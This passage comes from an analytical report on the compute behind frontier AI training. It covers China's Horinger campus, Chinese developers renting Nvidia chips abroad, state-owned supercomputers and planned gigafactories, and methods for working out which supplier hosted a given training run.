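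Moving fans and water vapor indicated that three of the four were running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to estimate that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B inside, or 81,000 H100e in total. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000.

| | Horinger, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e |
| IT power in use | 170 megawatts |
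| Capacity per megawatt | About 480 H100e |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion |
| Share of Colossus 2's capacity | 7% |
| Share of all 910C chips sold by March 2026 | About 11% |

A megawatt at Horinger provides about two-fifths as much computing power as a megawatt of Nvidia's GB200s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have the equivalent of 104,000 Nvidia H100s once its fourth building opens around the end of 2026, and 141,000 in early 2028. Only two other Chinese sites, one owned by the data-center company VNET and one by Huawei, seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

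Horinger is still big enough for a frontier run by the older definition. Huawei has reported reaching about 30% of rated speed when training Pangu Ultra. At that rate, all of Horinger's chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.30) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or 48 days.

Failures and restarts would extend the run to between two and four months if, as Cunningham assumes, large Ascend clusters make progress only 40–75% of the time.

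Huawei owns the chips at the Horinger campus, and its documents describe the servers as designed mainly for training and running large models. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many users. No public record connects a particular model to it, so it could be an in-house site for Pangu, a cloud for other developers or both. If outside developers train there, Huawei could measure their use as easily as Amazon measures Anthropic's, but it would answer to the Chinese government.

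### Developers that rent inside China

Smaller developers are more likely to rent because they have neither a cloud business nor a hedge fund's cluster. Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, both reported large payments for computing services in their prospectuses. Those payments are good evidence that both companies rent compute, but they do not show where either company did its largest training runs.

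*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report on documents for a deal to rent 32 servers inside the country. The US bars sales of the B300 to Chinese companies, and Moonshot disputes the documents. Even if they are genuine, the deal was too small to explain how Moonshot trained K3. At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would provide about 640 H100 equivalents, which would take about three and a half years to complete K3's estimated pretraining.

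The case shows how banned chips can go unrecorded. A Chinese supplier with smuggled servers and its customer both have a strong reason to hide them. American regulators cannot ask either of them for usage data, and Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese capacity does not include the chips.

### State and telecom computing centers

In 2023, China had 14 national supercomputing centers and 60 "intelligent computing" centers built for AI, according to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Local governments sponsor many of the AI centers, and state-owned telecom operators run large ones of their own. These public centers nominally have a lot of computing power, but few notable models have come out of them.

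Two examples are well documented. In 2021 Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, trained PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend chips at the laboratory. In 2024 the state-owned operator China Telecom said it had trained its TeleChat2 model entirely on Chinese chips. Training the 115-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3. China Telecom probably used its own data centers, which would make this in-house training by a state company. None of the models in the table above is documented as having been trained at a state center.

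Many of the centers also had few users. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. In July 2025, Reuters reported that some centers were using 20–30% of their capacity. These figures are rough and may have changed as demand for AI grew. For the Horinger area, Epoch AI relies on a reported rack occupancy of about 76%, but this measures the share of racks that contain equipment, not how much that equipment is used.

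Spare capacity may not help a frontier developer, because a large run needs thousands of similar chips on one fast network. Chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers use different software and communicate in different ways. Cunningham finds little public evidence of anyone training a single model across chips from several makers. A province could therefore have many idle chips and still be unable to host a run the size of K3. Such a mix of chips is more useful for experiments and for serving finished models.

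### Chinese developers in foreign data centers

Renting abroad gives Chinese companies access to Nvidia chips that they cannot legally import. This was legal until the US restricted it in November 2026. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) describes the rule. Documented cases from before the restriction vary greatly in size.

| Customer | Supplier or location | Reported capacity | Status |
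|---|---|---|---|
| At least 11 state-linked bodies | Foreign clouds, some through Chinese resellers | Mostly small | Sought or bought by 2024 |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Southeast Asia | Not reported | In use for training by May 2026 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s for $1.2 billion | Agreed December 2025 |
| Moonshot | Thailand | GB300s, number not reported | Alleged by a US official |
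| Moonshot | Indonesia | $150 million of Blackwell chips | Dropped November 2026 |
| Moonshot | European neoclouds | Not reported | Reportedly sought November 2026 |

The first row comes from public tender documents that Reuters found in 2024. Some named Amazon's cloud, but the buyers went through Chinese intermediaries, so Amazon's direct customer was a reseller. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 to use A100s and H100s this way. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 14,000 chip-hours, or 0.5% of what V3 needed. A research institute in Suzhou wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each. Those 4,000 chips could have completed a run the size of V3 in about three months, but the records did not identify the cloud provider.

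The procurement records show that foreign chips were easy to access and that resellers could hide who was using them. The records are weak evidence about frontier training because most of the purchases were tiny and private developers, unlike public bodies, don't publish tenders.

The commercial deals are much larger. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. Tencent's 15,000 chips would provide about 37,500 H100e. At 34% of rated speed, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three months, although nobody has reported what Tencent uses them for. These three companies own large clouds, so they are not purely in-house developers.

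The evidence on Moonshot is more contested. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that the company had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". By saying "likely", Kratsios made clear that he was inferring the purpose. He also accused the company of acquiring servers with the same chips. He published no evidence with the accusation, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with it, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*.

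Moonshot's later search for capacity makes the foreign route more plausible. Shortly before the rule, Hess (2026) reported the European inquiries in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* describes the Indonesian contract, which Moonshot dropped in the week of the announcement. At $1.34 to $3.29 per H100e-hour, the range seen in American contracts, $150 million would buy two to six times the computing in K3's estimated pretraining. A contract much smaller than Anthropic's can therefore provide enough computing for a leading Chinese model.

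The market's reaction also suggests that Chinese demand was substantial. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already told partners that at least 51% of their business must be non-Chinese. This requirement would be unnecessary unless Chinese customers made up close to half of some partners' business, or more. After the rule, rental prices for B300s fell and Asian data centers looked for American customers, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the methods the US is now restricting as ones that Chinese developers "have long relied on".

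### How much of the capacity was foreign

ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese companies' capacity on foreign clouds at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned roughly the same amount at the end of 2025. Foreign clouds would therefore provide about half of their total capacity in 2026 if the stock they own did not grow, and about a third if it doubled.

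Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the US would have 6 times as much computing capacity as Chinese firms in 2027 under existing conditions, and 12 times as much if the US stopped remote access, smuggling and sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. If American capacity is the same in both cases, those three sources would supply about half of Chinese firms' capacity under existing conditions, and remote access alone would supply less than half.

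Foreign clouds may have had a larger share of training than of capacity. A B300's rated speed is about 3.3 times that of an Ascend 910C, but Cunningham estimates that the closely related GB300 does 8 to 10 times as much work as a 910C in a large training run, because big Ascend clusters lose more time to communication and failures. The gap is smaller for serving users. A developer with Ascend chips at home and Nvidia chips in Malaysia would therefore do better to train in Malaysia and serve users from China.

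### What this means for the three claims

The claim that frontier AI is trained on rented capacity is plausible for China but unproven. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax all appear to rent, and even Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have rented abroad. But DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, Huawei probably trains on its own chips, and the largest companies can use their own clouds without telling anyone. The host is known for too few training runs to tell whether most used rented or owned compute.

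The concentration claim is false if it refers to American hyperscalers. The known suppliers include Chinese clouds, a Japanese company and operators in several Southeast Asian countries. The US was already investigating one of them, Megaspeed of Singapore, for supplying Chinese customers when the Commerce Department put it and six other Southeast Asian entities on a trade blacklist in November. American clouds have also expanded in the region, but none is the named supplier in any of the large cases above. A few companies may well dominate the rental market within China, but that concentration would help only a Chinese regulator.

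The coverage claim also fails. A verification duty on American clouds would have missed nearly all the large cases known before November 2026. A broader duty covering Nvidia chips in foreign data centers could have reached perhaps a third to a half of the capacity, and possibly a larger share of the training. If the US succeeds in keeping Chinese developers out of those data centers, their training will move to Chinese sites, where no supplier would be subject to a foreign duty.

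ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US needs customer verification or something similar to learn how Chinese companies use US chips. That is a good reason to verify customers at foreign data centers even if most Chinese training takes place elsewhere. But this aim conflicts with denying Chinese companies access, since a regulator learns nothing about customers who have been turned away.

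### How far uncertain chip numbers limit these conclusions

The available estimates are poor. Even for Horinger, where Epoch AI had satellite images, company documents and sales estimates, the high end of its range is four times the low end. Epoch AI bases its national total mainly on sales of Huawei chips and of chips that American companies designed to comply with export rules. The total excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, so it understates, by an unknown amount, the compute Chinese developers can use.

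A duty on foreign clouds to verify customers would cover most Chinese compute only if Chinese companies rented more abroad than they had at home. Better counts would change the foreign share but would not make it a majority. Suppose that the companies owned 1 million H100e, rented another 1 million abroad and had 500,000 from smuggling. Counting the smuggled chips would lower the foreign share from 50% to 40%, and those chips would be in places where no supplier would willingly report them.

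A more serious gap is the lack of records linking models to the machines that trained them. Outsiders can estimate Chinese companies' computing capacity to within perhaps a factor of two, but they cannot say who owns the machines behind most of those companies' leading models.

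## State-backed compute outside China

Governments outside China own several large supercomputers, and some are sponsoring much bigger sites that companies will run. None of these is publicly known to have hosted a frontier training run. The largest model documented as trained on a government-owned machine is probably Switzerland's Apertus, which used about one-eightieth as much compute as Grok 4. State-owned computers therefore barely affect the share of frontier training that runs on rented capacity.

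### Three meanings of sovereign compute

"Sovereign compute" can mean a machine that a government or public university owns, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. It can also mean a private site that a government helps pay for, as the EU plans to do with its AI gigafactories. The term also covers a foreign company's cloud placed inside a country so that local law governs it, such as Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in Germany.

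Who could verify users depends on the type of state-backed compute. A public supercomputing center usually allocates time to named projects, so it knows its users, but it may not legally count as a cloud provider. At a subsidized private site, a company supplies the computing and a government pays part of the bill. A foreign-owned sovereign cloud is an ordinary cloud with extra legal conditions.

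The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses the broader term "public compute" for any use of government funds to give particular groups access to computing, including vouchers for private clouds. A researcher with a voucher is an ordinary cloud customer, so some public compute is hyperscaler capacity.

State-controlled companies are hard to classify. Epoch AI lists a cluster belonging to the oil company Saudi Aramco as private, although the Saudi state owns most of Aramco. Epoch AI lists Stargate UAE as part public and part private.

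### How far the public share has fallen

Governments owned the leading AI supercomputer until at least mid-2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists Summit and Frontier in the United States and Sunway OceanLight in China as leaders before Meta and then xAI overtook them. But the government machines were mainly for science. The study compares only company systems with the largest training runs, because they "ran the vast majority" of runs.

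The study counts a system as public if a government or university owns it. A system is mixed if the public and private sectors both own it, or if a government paid more than 25% of the cost of a private project. The public share of computing performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in early 2025, while the private share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. Governments spend much less on each machine than companies do. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive public systems, cost about $600 million each, compared with about $7 billion for xAI's Colossus.

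The 15% is probably too high. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and governments publish much more about their machines than companies do. If the dataset included every public system and missed only private ones, the public share would have been

15% × (10% to 20%) = 1.5% to 3%.

Epoch AI has since retired the dataset, according to its *GPU clusters* page, so any update is rough. Total public capacity had been growing 1.8-fold a year and private capacity 2.7-fold. If those rates continued after March 2025, the public share would be about 9% in late 2026 by the study's measure.

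Counting machines gives a much lower figure. Six of the largest public systems outside China had about 98,000 H100e between them in mid-2025, which is 0.5% of the roughly 20 million H100e in the world at the end of that year. The count leaves out Chinese state centers, smaller machines and anything that opened later, but those would have to add about 900,000 H100e to bring the public share to 5%.

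### The machines that are running

The capacities, owners and most of the users below come from Epoch AI, whose entries for these systems date from mid-2025. The last column is based on the assumptions that chips achieve 34% of their rated speed, as before, and that the center gives every chip to one run.

| System | Capacity (H100e) | Owner | Operator | Main users | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
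| El Capitan, US | 44,000 | Department of Energy | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Government scientists | 78 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | EuroHPC and the Jülich center | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | European researchers | 140 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 11,000 | ETH Domain, a group of public universities and institutes | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Swiss universities | 310 |
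| Frontier, US | 7,300 | Department of Energy | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Government, academic and industry researchers | 240 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,100 | AIST, a national research institute | AIST | Japanese companies, universities and government | 560 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,400 | UK Research and Innovation | University of Bristol | Researchers and the government's AI safety body | 640 |

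Frontier finishes sooner than Alps despite its lower H100e capacity because H100e is based on 8-bit speed, and Frontier's chips are no faster in 8-bit work than in 16-bit work. In 16-bit work, Frontier matches about 14,600 H100s.

In theory, El Capitan could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three months, but that would mean stopping its main use, simulating nuclear weapons. A run the size of Grok 4's would take more than a year. El Capitan had 22% of the capacity of the largest company system in March 2025, and now has about 4% of Colossus 2's.

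Isambard-AI is smaller than the Microsoft cluster of about 7,900 H100 equivalents on which OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 in 2022. EuroHPC JU is the joint body through which the EU and European countries buy supercomputers. Its *AI Factories* describes hubs that use these machines to develop "cutting-edge generative AI models". JUPITER could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about a month, but today's largest runs are more than twenty times bigger.

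The US may soon build a more competitively sized public machine. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced two systems at Argonne National Laboratory, developed with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell chips, was due in 2026, and Solstice would have 100,000. At 2.5 H100e per chip, Solstice would have about 250,000 H100e and could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks. The department described the project as a partnership with industry investment, so Solstice might count as mixed rather than public.

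### The largest models trained on them

Apertus is an open language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released in September 2025. They trained it on Alps. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training Apertus took about a third as much compute as training GPT-4 did two years earlier, and just over 1% as much as training Grok 4, which came out two months before Apertus. The total is close to that for China Telecom's TeleChat2. At 34% of their rated speed, 4,096 of Alps' chips would need 53 days for the run, so a national center can provide this much compute without devoting the whole machine to it.

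American laboratories have tested larger models without fully training them. In 2023, Oak Ridge researchers ran a trillion-parameter model on part of the Frontier supercomputer and reached about 32% of the chips' rated speed. This is good evidence that government scientists can operate training software at scale, but the experiment only measured speed. Fully training the model would have needed far more computing time.

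*Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites a finding that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Academic researchers can rent more capacity from cloud providers, but they usually can't afford more than a few thousand chips, even for a short time.

### Europe's planned gigafactories

The EU plans to build AI gigafactories, which would be larger than its existing supercomputers. The European think tank interface describes them as sites with at least 100,000 H100e each, intended for training and running frontier models. Each would be four times the size of an AI factory. Public money would cover about a third of the capital cost, which would put the sites in the 2025 study's mixed category.

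The EU's AI gigafactories are still far from operating. In its mid-2025 entries, Epoch AI expected the first in the second half of 2026, but the EU only opened the call for bids on July 30, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). By then the number of sites had risen from five to seven. The EU hopes for more than €10 billion of public money, including contributions from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

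Only about €1 billion of that money was committed, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. At the $44 billion per gigawatt used earlier, a site with 100,000 H100e of GB200 chips would cost about $3.6 billion. The full €30 billion would be enough for seven sites of this minimum size, while €1 billion would pay for about a third of one.

Even the complete program would be modest by American standards. Seven sites of the minimum size would have 700,000 H100e, about as much as Amazon's New Carlisle campus had in 2026. Each site would match Colossus 1 as it was in September 2024, and its 100,000 H100e could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 34 days. It is unclear whether a European developer will want a whole site for a month, and the sites have no announced operators or main users yet.

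### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and the first phase of a 5-gigawatt campus. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. Its partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The partners announced in 2025 that G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

The UAE–US AI Campus has buildings but no confirmed computing capacity. Nagraj (2026) reported on December 8 in *UAE–US AI Campus* that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the site was then entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal use. Epoch AI roughly estimates 100,000 chips for this phase, or 250,000 H100 equivalents. That would be more than five times El Capitan's capacity and enough for a frontier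 training run.

OpenAI is expected to be the main user, but it may not train models there. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models, which sounds more like running models for users than training them. It is also unclear who will own the chips. If Oracle does, OpenAI will be its customer in Abu Dhabi, as it is at Abilene, and the state's role will be closer to a landlord's.

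War has made the rest of the campus uncertain. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the later phases will probably be spread across the country, with some facilities underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would protect the capacity better but make it harder to use all of it for one training run.

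G42 also builds for foreign clouds. Epoch AI lists three planned UAE data centers for Microsoft, with a combined capacity of about 85,000 H100e. The largest is probably the 100-megawatt site in Ajman, which Nagraj says G42's data-center company is about to deliver. Microsoft would be the cloud provider there, even though a company close to the state supplies the building.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

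Humain is an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, the state's main investment vehicle. Its first large cluster was planned to have 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which Epoch AI counts as equivalent to 45,000 H100s. Epoch AI's mid-2025 entry lists a planned opening date of 2026 and Humain as the owner, but no main user. There is no confirmed figure for how much of the cluster is running.

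In the longer term, Humain plans to have over a hundred times as much power capacity. In September 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the company was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and still planned more than 6 gigawatts. At $44 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for less than 60 megawatts, or about 1% of the plan.

The Gulf's best-documented large model was trained on an American cloud. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research center, trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. Training the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 18% of GPT-4's total. The state developer rented from a hyperscaler, which is the arrangement that customer verification assumes.

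Aramco's Metabrain, on the earlier list at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, took more compute to train than Falcon or Apertus. It took about a fifth as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest run with an estimate when Aramco announced Metabrain in 2024. The host of the training run is unconfirmed. It cannot have been the Aramco cluster on Epoch AI's list, which opened in January 2025 and is designed only for running finished models. If Aramco trained Metabrain on other hardware of its own, the run would be the largest known on a state-controlled company's machines outside China.

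### Classified systems

These findings apply only to the public record. Epoch AI compiled its list of supercomputers from news reports, company announcements, research papers and rankings such as the Top500, which owners enter voluntarily. A machine that a government keeps secret would not be on the list. Public sources therefore cannot show how many AI chips defense and intelligence agencies have, or whether any agency has trained a large model.

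Other kinds of evidence do not settle this either. Estimates based on chip sales include the chips that governments buy, but they do not separate secret purchases from those of other small owners. Satellite images rarely show who uses a site, which is also true of commercial campuses. If an agency rents from a commercial cloud, the chips count as the cloud company's. Even for a well-documented machine such as El Capitan, whose size and owner are public, much of the work is classified.

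## How far the kinds of evidence agree

The different kinds of evidence agree that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and they agree fairly well on how many chips the two companies have. The evidence is much weaker on where a developer trained a particular model, because only the developer and its suppliers can observe that directly.

### What each kind of source can observe

| Source | Direct observation | What has to be inferred | Who has an interest in the figure |
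|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' accounts | Their own runs, chips and sites | Whatever they leave out, usually the run's size and any stages done elsewhere | The developer, and suppliers that want credit |
| Chip-sales models | Manufacturers' revenue and some large purchases | Each buyer's share, when the chips start running, who uses them | Chip makers, though false revenue figures are illegal |
| Filings | Payments, commitments and owned equipment | Which chips the money buys and what they do | The company selling shares, though investors can sue |
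| Site observation | Buildings, cooling equipment and power | The chips inside, their user and the work | Site owners, whose statements fill the gaps |
| Press leaks | A document or one person's account | Whether it is complete, current and honest | The leaker and the document's author |

A source with a stake in the matter can be accurate but omit important facts. NVIDIA named the racks that OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex, which advertises NVIDIA's product, but not the cloud company that ran them. Filings can also be misleading when only one side has filed. Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* estimated the company's finances from public records and found its largest known contract in a competitor's filing. The prospectus then showed that Anthropic had made larger commitments than that to Google and Amazon.

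Leaks vary more in quality than the other kinds of evidence. The 2024 breakdown of OpenAI's compute spending comes from documents that investors saw that September, and Epoch AI warns that the last quarter is therefore a projection. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 are better evidence, because they were audited and, according to Cape Fear Advisors, the Financial Times verified the reporting.

Two estimates can also agree because they share an input. Epoch AI's figures for Google DeepMind and Meta start from its own estimates of what the parent companies own, so they can't be used to check those estimates.

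### OpenAI: power and spending

OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is the best case for a cross-check. The power it disclosed gives 1.74 million H100e. Epoch AI also tried starting from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. A year's total has to be turned into a rate at the end of the year, which is higher because spending was growing. With steady growth between the two years, the rate would be about $24 billion a year. Epoch AI's result of 1.64 million H100e then implies a price of

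$24.4 billion ÷ (1.64 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.70 per H100e-hour,

which is reasonable for large contracts that year.

The two results differ by only 6%, partly by luck. The spending model's 90% range runs from 1.14 to 2.41 million. For the end of 2024, the same two methods give 506,000 and 384,000, a gap of about 30%. Both methods rely on figures that originated at OpenAI. But one method assumes a mix of chips and the other assumes prices, so a large mistake in either would probably have made the results differ more.

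Nvidia's annual report provides a partly independent check. In it, Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. If OpenAI used 1.74 million of the more than 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by then, its share was about 13%, which is consistent with a meaningful amount of revenue.

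### Anthropic: 75% or 42% of OpenAI

The same comparison works badly for Anthropic. OpenAI's memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Some of the gap disappears when the two figures measure the same thing:

| Measure | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Power at the end of 2025 | 74% |
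| H100e at the end of 2025 | 68% |
| Average H100e during 2025, if both grew steadily | 63% |
| 2025 compute bill, using Anthropic's filing | 45% |
| 2025 cloud spending, using press reports | 42% |

The share falls from 74% to 68% mainly because Epoch AI adjusts OpenAI's power slightly upward and because Amazon's Trainium2 does less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. It falls again, to 63%, because a year's bill covers the whole year and Anthropic started the year further behind. The $7.3 billion in Anthropic's filing is slightly more than the press had reported.

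Anthropic would therefore have had 63% of OpenAI's computing for 45% of the money, which means paying about 29% less per H100e-hour. That is plausible for a fleet with so many Trainium chips and TPUs, though neither company publishes its prices. If the memo's power figures are for total facility power instead of IT power, the discount would need to be only about 17%.

Epoch AI also suggests that Anthropic's growth came late in the year, so it paid for much of its capacity for only a few months. The site records give this little support. Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and New Carlisle had reached 300,000 by June. The total, about 509,000, is almost exactly what Anthropic would have had in the middle of the year if it had grown steadily. However, Anthropic may not have been using or paying for all of New Carlisle by then.

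Bias in the memo is unlikely to explain the gap. OpenAI was writing for its own investors, so it was more likely to understate a competitor's capacity, and if it did, the true gap is wider.

On balance, the power figure is closer to the truth. If Anthropic had 42% of OpenAI's capacity, it had about 730,000 H100e. The Indiana campus and another Amazon site in Mississippi probably gave it 500,000 to 700,000 in Trainium chips alone, which would leave very little for the TPUs and Nvidia chips it also rented in large numbers. The choice has only a modest effect on the rental claim, since using 730,000 would lower the renters' share of the five developers' capacity from 48% to 44%.

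### From a fleet to a training run

Even perfect capacity figures would not show where a developer trained a given model. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs would make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. If experiments got half as many operations per dollar as final runs, that share would be 18%.

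A developer's total computing capacity is also a poor guide to the size of its training runs. OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, yet Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released that August, took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

A developer's total capacity identifies who supplied a training run only when the developer has a single supplier. In 2024 Microsoft owned the data centers that OpenAI used for training, research and inference, so Microsoft was the supplier for every run. By 2026 OpenAI was training frontier models both at Oracle's Abilene site and on Microsoft's Fairwater machines, as OpenAI confirms, so its total capacity no longer identifies the supplier. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research and development, according to Denain and Wu, which shows that its runs are rented but not from which cloud provider.

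The estimate for GPT-4.5 shows how much better site evidence can be when it is available. Epoch AI based its estimate of the run's cost on a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, with 40,000 to 100,000 H100s working for 90 to 165 days. At 34% of rated speed, the cluster would have performed between 1.0 × 10²⁶ and 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the 6.4 × 10²⁵ on Epoch AI's list of models. A middle value of 2.2 × 10²⁶ would raise the lowest rented share in the earlier FLOP tally from 28% to 34%, but the rental claim would still fail by that measure.

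### A procedure for attributing a run

1. Establish what the developer trained and when. A new base model needed its own pretraining, while an update may have needed only post-training.
2. Look for a statement by the developer or a supplier that names both the model and the site. A general description of the developer's infrastructure is weaker.
3. Find out who owned the chips at that site during the run, because owners and tenants change.
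4. Check that enough chips of the right type were running in time.
5. List the other places where the developer could have done the work, and try to rule them out.
6. Grade each answer separately: whether the hardware was rented, whether a hyperscaler supplied it, and which company that was.

Confidence is high if a direct statement matches the site records, or if the answer is the same for every plausible host. It is medium if one answer fits the evidence clearly better than the others, and low if several fit about equally well.

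GPT-5.5 is a well-documented example. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes the model as having its own pretraining, so this was a full training run. OpenAI says it trained the model at Abilene on Oracle's cloud, using GB200 chips. Oracle owned the chips. Two buildings at the site had probably been running since September 2025. NVIDIA says that it and OpenAI had set up a cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs, which completed several large training runs. Greg Brockman later told Stratechery that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, so GPT-5.5 used no more than 100,000.

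In March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was training a model at Abilene that he hoped would be the best in the world. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects such remarks, took this to mean GPT-6. Altman more likely meant GPT-5.5, which came out the next month and which OpenAI said was trained at Abilene. OpenAI did not distinguish between the stages of training, so some of the work may have taken place on Microsoft's machines at Fairwater.

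One poorly documented example is the update to its leading Claude model that Anthropic announced in the same week as Astra, as Axios reported in September 2026. Anthropic has not named a host for it, but owned hardware is easy to rule out. If all of the $482 million that Global Data Center Hub reports for property and equipment in the first half of the year had gone on computing hardware, it would have bought about 16 megawatts of GB200s, or some 19,000 H100e. That is half of what a 10²⁶ FLOP run lasting 90 days needs.

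The supplier is much harder to identify. Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX were all providing capacity by then, and the first Anthropic Direct site opened during the year. Anthropic calls Amazon its main training partner, so Amazon is the best single guess. But Forlini reports that Anthropic can spread its work across cloud providers, so the model may well have had more than one supplier.

| Question | GPT-5.5 | Claude update, September 2026 |
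|---|---|---|
| Was the hardware rented? | Yes (high) | Yes (high) |
| Did a hyperscaler supply it? | Yes, if Oracle counts (high) | Probably, for most of the work (medium) |
| Which company? | Oracle for at least part of the run (high), Oracle for all of it (medium) | Amazon, Google or both (low) |

A lack of disclosure therefore only slightly weakens the rental claim for these two developers. It weakens the coverage claim much more, because a duty limited to hyperscalers would miss any training that Anthropic did at SpaceX.

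### Errors that change the rented share

Several common mistakes can change the answer by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. The table shows how each one changes the end-2025 capacity figures for the five American developers.

| Mistake | Example | Correct rented share | Mistaken share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting announced capacity as operating | Giving OpenAI 10 gigawatts instead of 1.9 | 48% | 76% |
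| Counting sold chips as running | Assuming that all of Google's and Meta's chips were installed | 48% | 41% |
| Counting owners as users | Giving DeepMind and Meta's laboratory all of their parents' chips | 48% | 27% |
| Counting leases as purchases | Treating Anthropic's first gigawatt of leased TPUs as its own, once running | 58% | 39% |
| Counting inference as training | Including the chips that serve users | 36–45% | 48% |

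The first mistake is easy to make because companies announce capacity years before it exists. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, and readers can easily take "secured" to mean "running". The inflated share in the table also depends on nobody making the same mistake about Meta or SpaceX, which announce large projects too.

Chip sales cause a smaller version of the problem, because chips are bought before they are running. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. The estimates for Google and Meta start from chips bought, while those for OpenAI and Anthropic start from power in use, so ignoring the delay makes Google and Meta, which own their chips, look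 larger than they should compared with the other two.

Confusing the owners of chips with their users can distort estimates in two ways. Assigning all of Google's chips to DeepMind, including the ones Anthropic rents, understates the rented share. Treating all of the hyperscalers' chips as capacity for rent overstates how concentrated that capacity is.

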